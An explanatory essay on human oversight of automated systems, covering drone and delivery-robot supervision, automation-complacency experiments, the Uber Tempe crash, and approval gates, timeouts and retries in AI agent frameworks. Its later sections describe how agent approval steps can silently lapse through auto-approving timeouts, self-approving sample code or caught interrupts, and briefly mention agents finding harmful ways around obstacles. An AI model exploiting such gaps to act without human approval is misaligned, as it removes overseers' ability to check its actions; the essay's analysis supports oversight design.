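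In a third accident, at Wallsend in north-east England in December 2019, a survey drone developed a satellite-positioning and compass error and fell back to a mode that required a person to fly it manually. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that it drifted with the wind and struck the roof of a house. Someone who normally supervises automatic flights gets little practice at flying by hand, and here the need arose without warning.

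These cases don't show how often a return goes well, because successful returns leave little public record. Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) rules for small drones, operators must report accidents that cause serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property. They don't have to report a drone that loses its link and lands safely at its base. The delivery company Zipline said in 2025 that its drones had flown more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. That record suggests its fallbacks work well, but it includes flights where pilots intervened and doesn't show how many flights needed a fallback.

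### What a pilot costs per delivery

Part 107 normally requires a pilot or a chain of observers to keep a drone in sight throughout its flight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Suppose a delivery takes 12 minutes of flying and each person costs $30 an hour. If the drones are always busy, the wages per delivery are:

| People on duty | Wages per delivery |
|---|---|
| One pilot and one observer per drone | $12.00 |
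| One pilot per drone | $6.00 |
| One pilot per 6 drones | $1.00 |
| One pilot per 10 drones | 60 cents |
| One pilot per 20 drones | 30 cents |
| One pilot per 40 drones | 15 cents |

Removing the observer saves $6, and going from one drone per pilot to ten saves another $5.40. After that, little is left to save, as with robotaxis. A company delivering a $15 meal can hardly afford $12 in wages for the flight, but cutting those wages from 30 cents to 15 would make little difference.

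In 2023, the FAA gave Zipline an exemption that removed the need for observers in Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, when flying the Sparrow, a drone that drops packages by parachute. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* describes the change as a way to make the service more scalable and affordable. FAA notices from 2020 on the design criteria for the Sparrow and several rival drones described operations with up to 20 aircraft per pilot, although approval of a design is separate from permission to fly at that ratio.

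Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has permission for one pilot to fly six at once. Since each drone flies up to eight hours a day, the company calculates that one pilot can support at least 18, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. This works if the flights are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a storm sets off alarms at ten properties at once, four drones have to stay on the ground until others land.

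Companies can also save money without having each pilot fly more drones at once. An FAA exemption document describes how UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone business, planned to move its pilots from the delivery sites to a centre in Kentucky, where they would control flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. Suppose a pilot at one site earns $240 for an eight-hour shift and handles ten packages, which takes two hours of flying. The wages come to $24 a package. If the same pilot covers three such sites from Kentucky, that falls to $8. The pilot still flies one drone at a time, so some packages have to wait.

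A pilot in another state relies on instruments to check the sky and detect gusts, and on someone else to reach a drone that has come down in a car park, while a pilot on site can do all of this in person.

### Part 108: a coordinator in place of a pilot

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal called Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would let companies deliver packages, survey land and spray crops at or below 400 feet without applying for an individual waiver. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load.

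Larger and riskier operations would need a certificate and two kinds of staff. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and training, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once, so the fact sheet gives no maximum number per coordinator.

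AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety* points out that the proposed Part 108 moves responsibility from individual pilots to companies. A National Academies text on the older Part 107 rules calls the control link an inherent requirement for safety because of the remote pilot's role, even when a small drone follows a preprogrammed route. Part 108 still requires adequate radio coverage and procedures for losing it.

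Operators would also have to report unplanned and precautionary landings and any loss of control or communication. Unlike Part 107, this requirement would produce a record of fallbacks, including those that ended well. It is broader than the reporting duty in the UN rules for automated vehicles, which covers failures to reach a safe stop.

#### The objections

By October 2025, the FAA had received more than 3,000 comments on its proposed Part 108 rule for flying drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Many operators objected that the rule would effectively prevent manual flying, because coordinators would give high-level commands through simplified controls. They argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies that rely on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025).

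Their argument is strong for an inspection pilot who flies one drone around a bridge every day, but weaker for a coordinator with 20 delivery drones, who would have to take over one aircraft in an emergency while the other 19 flew on. The Wallsend accident shows how little manual control may help someone who is not ready to use it. A rule could allow manual flying for operators who stay in practice and still forbid companies from relying on it as the fallback for a large fleet.

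The Pilot Institute, a training company, warned that companies could save money by giving flight coordinators minimal training courses, DroneXL (2025) reports. Airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while Part 108 has no comparable standard test for flight coordinators. Companies had already been looking for cheaper ways to qualify staff. Zipline, for instance, petitioned the FAA to accept a driving licence from its pilots instead of a medical certificate.

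The most contested provision covers right of way. Drones would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, using a system called ADS-B, but in some circumstances a crewed aircraft without it would have to yield to the drone. There are exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

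A human observer can see a crop-spraying plane even if it isn't broadcasting its position. A drone that relies on broadcasts cannot detect such a plane, and the plane's pilot may not spot a small drone in time to give way. Part 108 would also bar drones from broadcasting over ADS-B, so even a well-equipped plane would not receive their positions that way. AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 American pilots and aircraft owners, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, however it is equipped. That would replace more of what the observer did, but it requires cameras, radar or microphones, which add cost and weight.

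Diana Furchtgott-Roth, of the Heritage Foundation, defends the proposal, arguing that it formalises flights that companies already make under waivers and builds in strong safety margins. The waiver flights are evidence, but they had certificated pilots and conditions that the FAA set for each operator, so they are weaker evidence of how the same flights would go under coordinators trained only by their employer.

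The FAA's Part 108 rule is late. An executive order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), but in January the FAA reopened comments on right of way. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July. The text was not public, so the coordinator's role may have changed. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review the next day, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, companies need individual permission and must negotiate the ratio of drones to operators.

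### Seoul's delivery robots

Pavement robots have an easier fallback than drones because they can stop. In South Korea, human attendants have moved farther from the robots in stages. Asia Economy's *Oh?* describes how, in 2021, staff still walked with the delivery robots of Woowa Brothers, which runs the food-delivery app Baemin. In 2022, the government dropped its requirement for on-site staff, according to Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*.

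When Woowa Brothers began commercial deliveries in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025, one controller continuously watched two or three robots on a screen. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that one person was responsible for at least ten robots by April 2026 and more than 20 by December. The company changed the monitoring system as well as the robots. Operators no longer watch continuously but receive a specific task when a robot needs help. This escalation system catches only the problems that a robot detects.

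Assigning many robots to one operator greatly reduces staff costs. Twenty robots working 14 hours a day with one operator use 420 operator hours in a 30-day month. The robots drive about 7,000 km in that month, so each kilometre takes 3.6 minutes of operator time, or $1.80 at $30 an hour. With one operator for every 2.5 robots, the same fleet would need eight operators at a time, and their wages would come to $14.40 per kilometre.

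Even $1.80 is far more than the roughly 9 cents a mile that Waymo's remote staff cost at the same assumed wage. The robots average less than 1 km per working hour, presumably because they spend much of the day waiting or being loaded. More orders would therefore cut the cost per kilometre even if each operator supervised no more robots than now.

#### What 99.2% leaves out

Woowa Brothers announced on 2 December 2026 that, according to its own operating data, its robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Lee (2026) reports the figure in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* but does not say where staff step in. The headline also presents the figure as a share of journeys, which could be very different from the share of distance.

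Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, adds that staff steer the robots through every crossing, but cites only the Korea Times article for the Seoul figures. This is unlikely, because the 0.8% of the route that a robot does not complete alone is only 8 metres per kilometre, roughly the width of one two-lane street, and a robot in central Seoul probably crosses more than that. Staff may still help at the hardest crossings, or approve crossings that the robot then makes by itself, which might not count as assisted distance.

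The number of interventions is just as uncertain. The 0.8% figure means one intervention per kilometre if a person typically moves the robot 8 metres each time, or one per 10 km if they move it 80 metres. Woowa Brothers says interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, but the published figures do not include that initial level.

A small share of distance can carry most of the danger. Let s be the share of distance spent in difficult places, and suppose a metre there is r times as dangerous as a metre elsewhere. The difficult places then account for this share of the total risk:

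sr / (sr + 1 − s).

If s is 0.8%, they account for half the risk when r is 124, and 80% when r is 500. Ratios that high are plausible for the risk of a car hitting the robot, which is close to zero on a pavement and much higher in a road. The pavement may matter more for the risk of the robot hitting a pedestrian. The current model weighs just under 100 kg and can travel at 15 km/h, according to *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026). At that speed it has nine times the kinetic energy it has at 5 km/h, a slow walking pace.

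The robots have also driven only about 40,000 km in total. Even if none had seriously injured anyone, a standard statistical bound would allow a true rate of up to one serious injury per 13,000 km, or about one every two months at the current mileage.

Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 pavement robots in the United States, said in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds in difficult, crowded places by more than 50%, Rojas reports. As with the fall in Waymo's requests for help, the drop in interventions could reflect better driving or more risk-taking. A city would need collision and near-miss figures to tell which.

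Stopping can itself harm people on a pavement. In a widely shared video from Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Nobody was controlling it remotely, and the company said that a safety system meant to predict people's movements and give way had instead put the robot in his path. Stuck robots also depend on passers-by. Researchers who studied online videos found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot to free it, which the company would otherwise have to send someone to do.

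## Experiments and a fatal crash: how well people watch reliable machines

Woowa Brothers' operators no longer watch their delivery robots continuously, which saves wages. Another reason to avoid continuous monitoring is that people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less over time. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and they were studying it in pilots and plant operators long before anyone supervised a robotaxi or a coding agent.

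### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make the remaining human work harder. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that maintains that skill.

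An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly, like the Cruise staff who connected to a car within five seconds of a crash, gets no such preparation.

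Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this job, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Someone who allows one approval prompt after another may likewise not be taking in what the prompts say.

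Bainbridge also objected to graceful degradation. An automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault so well that nobody sees a trend until the fault is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Her paper argues from other people's studies, mostly of control rooms and cockpits. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly on a city street, where there is always something to look at. But even on a busy street, the car may leave the person with nothing to do.

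### What the experiments found

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

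The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group caught substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the varying-reliability group. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

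The second result suggests that people can monitor a machine well for half an hour if they have nothing else to do, but do it less well when other work competes for their attention. A company that gives its monitoring staff extra duties, because monitoring alone looks like idle time, may therefore lose much of the monitoring.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar flight simulation with 120 people who were not pilots, and again found more complacency when reliability was constantly high. Indramani Singh worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent replication. Both studies also needed failures to happen often enough to be counted. A supervisor of a well-developed driverless car might wait months for a serious failure, and an experiment lasting a few hours can't reproduce that wait.

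In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that it appears when several tasks compete for attention. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

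Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A sensible person with several instruments to watch looks least often at the most reliable one, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that the person looked less often than the best possible strategy required. If the person was already looking often enough, telling them to pay more attention will only make them neglect something else.

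People also miss rare things when they are looking straight at the evidence. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged this result in 2007. When they let people correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggests that many came from answering "no" too quickly out of habit. If an agent waited a few seconds after each approval and showed a cancel button, people might catch some of these mistakes.

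### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip.

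| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The software keeps reclassifying her, as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle" |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and the woman is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger and begins a one-second pause |
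| about 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not programmed it to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, even though operators said they routinely encountered people doing so.

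Uber's engineers added the one-second pause deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. If avoiding a collision seemed to require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited a second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. If the car could still avoid the collision after the pause, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because the engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash.

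The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, but the alert came when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman, too late to react. Only someone already watching the road could have helped. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. It would also have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo assumed in the simulation that the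 sensors worked ideally, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

#### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet to make note-taking simpler, and it gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company said this let it increase the number of test cars. With one operator per car, the same staff can test for up to twice as many hours, so Uber could use the saving to test more instead of cutting its wage bill.

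At the $30 an hour assumed for Waymo's staff, a second operator would have cost about $20 for the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads that night. The NTSB found that the change to one operator removed a second person who could keep watch and remind the driver of her duties, and gave the remaining operator more to do. In the terms of the 1993 experiment, monitoring became one of several tasks instead of the only one. The tablet did not distract her before the crash, since she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

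She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. If a second person had looked away just as often, and independently, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. But colleagues who chat or share a screen do not look away independently, and the review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams are affected too.

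The car's usual reliability helped make this behaviour seem safe. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

The NTSB regarded prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but complacency does not explain everything she did, because she chose to stream a show. Other operators had broken the rule too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 who had used phones in its cars. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

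The company had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Regular checks would have taken little time. If a supervisor had looked at ten still pictures taken at random from her drive, there was a 98% chance that at least one would have shown her looking down, and on average three or four would have. At ten seconds per picture, checking ten a week for each of the 254 operators in Tempe would have taken the 16 supervisors a combined seven hours a week.

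Cost, design and complacency reinforced each other. The engineers could limit the car's automatic braking because an operator was there to watch the road, and Uber could switch off Volvo's system for the same reason. Managers then removed the second operator and rarely checked the one who remained. Each decision made the car depend more on one person's attention, while its reliability gave that person less reason to watch the road.

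After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours, though two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half hour. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and removed the one-second pause. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

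The NTSB recommended that Uber's unit finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. The agency closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing systems they had to use.

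In Tempe, the legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this conclusion highly surprising, given how much of the evidence concerned the company. If people are "very poor at this task", as the NTSB wrote, a plan that relies on someone doing it well is likely to fail with any operator.

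The operator only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had a steering wheel, brakes and a clear view, and the company had told her not to use a phone. But she had no control over the disabled automatic braking, the late alert or the decision to have her work alone. The remote worker who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus had less control, because they could answer only the question the car sent.

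Blame can also give a company an economic reason to keep a monitor who prevents few accidents, if the monitor absorbs much of the legal risk. The company then pays for someone who looks like an intervention point but seldom works as one. To detect this, it would have to measure how many failures its monitors catch rather than count how many are on duty.

### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise software agents face a related difficulty, because a plan can look right but be wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people use a language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied how much users took part in each stage.

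The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where the execution needed it. But users easily trusted plans that were merely plausible. The Tempe operator had become complacent after completing her route dozens of times, whereas the participants in He's study had not seen the agents succeed over a long period. More vigilance might not have helped them much, because they were already reading the plan. They would have needed better evidence of whether each step was correct, such as the actual flight and price beside the ones they had asked for.

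The experiment also does not show how the same people would behave after approving hundreds of plans. Anthropic's data come closer to that situation and suggest that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. But interrupting more often does not show that users catch a larger share of the errors.

### Remove the check or redesign it

Some engineers conclude from this research that companies should remove checks that people perform badly. Others conclude that companies should redesign them. The cost of catching one error helps to show when each is right. If a person earns w per second and spends t seconds on each check, the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the person notices a share d of those errors, each error caught costs

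C = wt / (ed).

At $30 an hour, a ten-second check costs about 8 cents. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases and the person notices 80% of the errors, each catch costs about $10. Suppose the machine improves until it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the person grows complacent and notices only 40% of the errors. Each catch then costs about $2,100, because rarer errors raise the cost a hundredfold and complacency doubles it again. Checking at that price is easily justified if it prevents a death, but not if it prevents a $50 mistake in an order.

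The evidence for removing human intervention points is strongest where a failure develops in seconds and a machine can respond. In simulations, Volvo's brakes did better than the Tempe operator, and Uber's simulation suggested that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A machine's advice can also add work without improving the result. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

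A company can spend the savings from removing a human check on a better automatic safeguard. Uber instead switched off Volvo's automatic braking and cut the number of operators. Removing the check also doesn't address errors that the machine can't detect, and catching those may be the main reason to have a person there.

Several experiments support redesign. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether people monitor automation better after doing its task themselves. Participants in a flight simulation missed many automation failures during their first 40 minutes. Some then took over the automated monitoring task for ten minutes, and when the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. In the earlier *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had discussed this approach,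 called adaptive automation, as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Manual periods would suit a safety driver better than a remote assistant, because EU rules forbid remote assistants to drive the car. Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 also takes up 11% of a shift, and the company loses whatever the automation would have done better in that time.

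Planting test faults lets a person see errors more often without making the machine worse. In airport security, software already inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A robotaxi company could send its remote staff recorded scenes in which the right answer is no, and a coding tool could show a harmful command that it would never run.

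Planting one fault for every 50 real requests would measure how well people check and add only 2% to their workload. After 100 planted faults, a company would know the share its staff catch to within about ten percentage points. Without planted faults, collecting 100 errors would take a million requests if the machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In the 1993 experiment, however, people monitored better when reliability varied. Telling people about each test immediately afterwards should reduce the loss of trust, but staff might also learn to recognise the tests and relax the rest of the time. Wolfe's results suggest that more frequent targets would help, but do not show how long the benefit would last once the tests stopped.

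Rotation is simpler. Two people already in a test car can swap between watching and taking notes every half hour at no extra cost in wages. A lone operator can rotate only if the company pays for a relief or stops the car. Fewer approval prompts would save money and demand less attention, but none of these experiments compared many prompts with a few well-placed ones. The case for fewer prompts rests on the finding that people monitor badly when they have competing tasks, and it depends on the software prompting at the right moments.

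Active questions, such as asking a remote worker where the pedestrian is instead of whether to proceed, may improve the remaining human checks. These questions take longer to answer, so a company that measures its staff on speed has a reason not to use them.

Neither removal nor redesign solves every case. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

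## Retries, timeouts and approval steps in AI agent frameworks

Developers often build AI agents with a framework, ready-made code that runs the model, calls its tools and handles errors. Frameworks offer both approval steps and automatic retries, but the defaults can make it easier to continue without a person. Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably, retries failed steps by default, but a developer has to build each approval step.

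### How an approval step works

LangGraph, a widely used framework from the company LangChain, divides an agent into steps called nodes. One node might call the model and another might run the model's tool calls. To add an approval step, the developer calls the "interrupt" function where the agent should pause and includes the question for the person to answer. According to LangChain, the developer also needs a place to save the agent's state and an ID for the paused run. When the agent reaches the interrupt, LangGraph saves the state and passes the question to the application, which shows it to someone and later resumes the run with their answer.

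The resumed node restarts from its first line. If it sent an email before requesting approval, it sends the email again when it resumes. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node. After a long wait, the agent should also look up prices, stock levels and policies again, because they may have changed.

An ordinary coding mistake can remove an approval step. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal that programs use for errors. If the developer's code catches every exception at that point, it also catches this one, and the run never pauses. The agent may then carry out the action without approval, depending on what the code does next. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within a node. If the node skips a question when it runs again, a person's "yes" can be applied to a different question.

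The OpenAI Agents SDK attaches approval to individual tools. A developer can require it every time a tool that cancels orders is used, or require it for an email tool only when the subject line contains "refund". When the model calls such a tool, the SDK records a pending approval instead of running the tool, and returns the saved state to the application, which approves or rejects the call and resumes the run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends saving a version label with the state if approvals may take a while, because the developers might change the model, its instructions or its tools in the meantime.

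A developer can supply a function that approves or rejects some kinds of call without asking a person, or let one approval cover all later calls to the same tool. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the sample program prints "Approval required" and then approves the cancellation itself. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a developer who copied the code unchanged would have an approval step that involves no person. The sample in the other guide prompts someone at the keyboard and treats any answer except "yes" as a refusal.

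Temporal records the progress of each task so that it can continue after a crash. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, the program notifies someone and waits for their decision. It can wait for days without using computing power. Keeping a software agent waiting therefore costs much less than keeping a robotaxi stopped, though the company still pays the person who answers.

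### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for a person's decision. The OpenAI SDK also leaves the run paused until the application resumes it, and its guide describes no timeout. According to Anthropic, its kit for building agents works similarly, although a developer can let the program shut down and resume later. An indefinite wait keeps the decision with a person, but a request that nobody has seen can look the same as one that somebody is considering. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* lists a missing timeout as a common mistake.

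A developer who sets a timeout has to choose what happens when it expires. Temporal's sample agent stops waiting after five minutes and does not act. *Approval Pattern* also shows a slower version, which emails a manager when the first deadline passes and allows another 24 hours before rejecting the request. A sample from Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, waits seven days and then escalates or rejects the request. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out.

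Other timeouts approve the action. HiveMQ's platform, which runs agents on factory data, by default waits five minutes and then executes the action "as if a person approved it". HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* recommends a stricter "controlled" setting for high-impact actions and says such actions never run without explicit approval. But it also tells developers to set the timeout action to "reject", so relying on the default would be unwise. A new HiveMQ agent requests no approvals until someone configures them.

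HiveMQ discusses what to do when an agent works overnight and approval requests expire before anyone sees them. A company can notify someone on call, run the agent only in staffed hours, or approve requests automatically after a short timeout. The first option costs wages and the second reduces output. The third avoids both problems, but nobody checks the action, and HiveMQ recommends it only for actions that can go unchecked.

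*Timeout*, from Agno, another agent framework, similarly suggests approving if the output is low-risk and delay is costly, skipping the step if it is optional, and cancelling the whole task if going ahead without review is unacceptable. In one example, an email draft counts as approved after five minutes, and the next step sends it. That may be acceptable for the example's email about a team lunch, but the same code could send an email to a customer.

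Rejecting a request on timeout is not always safe either. In HiveMQ's own example, an agent requests approval to stop a production line because a measurement has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the timeout rejects the request and the line keeps running. Rejection leaves things as they are, so it protects people only if the current situation is safe. For this action, approval might be the better default, provided that engineers have made an unattended stop safe.

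Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Developers can also run it non-interactively, for instance as a nightly job, with nobody there to answer. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.302 these runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless the developer's rules or code allow it.

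Anthropic suggests getting such calls approved by adding rules that allow them or by starting the run in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions. If that model blocks too many actions, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, but an unattended run continues without the blocked actions. A developer whose nightly job keeps failing has a good reason to do either. A narrow rule, such as permission to run one particular test command, gives up little oversight, but a broad one can remove an intervention point from every later run as well.

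OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, has a separate setting for when it cannot reach an approval screen. A sample configuration from OpenClaw sets this to "deny", which only has an effect if the agent asks for approval. However, according to OpenClaw, a version from May 2026 ran commands without approval prompts unless the user tightened the default settings.

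### Retries, replacements and partial results

There is a good case for automatic retries, because paying a person to restart runs when a server was briefly busy would be a waste. Long and Runkle (2026), in *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph*, point out that a 1% rate of temporary failures is minor in a demonstration but adds up over dozens of steps. If each step fails at that rate, about 26% of 30-step runs would have at least one failure. With one retry per step, and assuming failures are independent, only about 0.3% of runs would still fail.

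Retries usually come at growing intervals, so that an agent recovers quickly from a brief fault without flooding a service that is down for longer. By default, Temporal waits one second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time up to 100 seconds, with no limit on the number of attempts. If a step fails immediately every time, Temporal will retry it about 41 times in the first hour. Long and Runkle's sample policy starts at half a second and gives up after three attempts, so the waits total only about a second and a half.

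Retrying helps only if the cause of the failure can go away by itself. It may work when a server is briefly busy, but not when a card number is invalid. By default, LangGraph does not retry several kinds of error that usually indicate a programming mistake, whereas Temporal retries every kind unless the developer lists exceptions. Temporal's documentation says it is better to surface permanent failures than to retry them. Temporal's *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* describes how to pause a task once its retries run out and wait for a person to correct the data or approve continuing. This keeps an intervention point, though the person gets involved later than they would without the retries.

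Developers can also have the agent try something different. According to LangChain, a LangGraph program can read the number of the current attempt and switch to another service after a few failures. When the retries run out, separate code can switch to a cheaper model, alert someone, undo earlier steps or apologise to the user. For a flight booking, Long and Runkle suggest cancelling the ticket, refunding the payment and releasing the seat, in that order, undoing only the steps that took place. Another option is to show the error to the agent's model so that it can adjust its approach, though agents have sometimes found harmful ways around an obstacle.

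Graceful degradation can mean switching to a cheaper model or returning a partial result, such as a report written without a source the agent could not open. The user may not realise this has happened unless the system notifies them.

Some actions are dangerous to repeat. If a payment company charges a customer but its confirmation gets lost, a retry may charge the customer twice. The usual remedy is to send the same reference number with every attempt so that the payment company can recognise a duplicate. If the payment company doesn't support this, LangChain recommends moving the payment out of any step that retries automatically. LangChain also recommends treating a missing confirmation as an unknown outcome and asking the payment company what happened. In LangGraph, retries don't interfere with approvals, because an interrupt bypasses the retry and error-handling code and the run pauses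 as usual.

### How retries hide mistakes

The retries described so far respond to errors that a program can easily detect, such as a lost connection. Agents can also retry when an automatic check rejects their work, for example when new code fails its tests. This kind of retry is riskier because a check can pass a wrong result.

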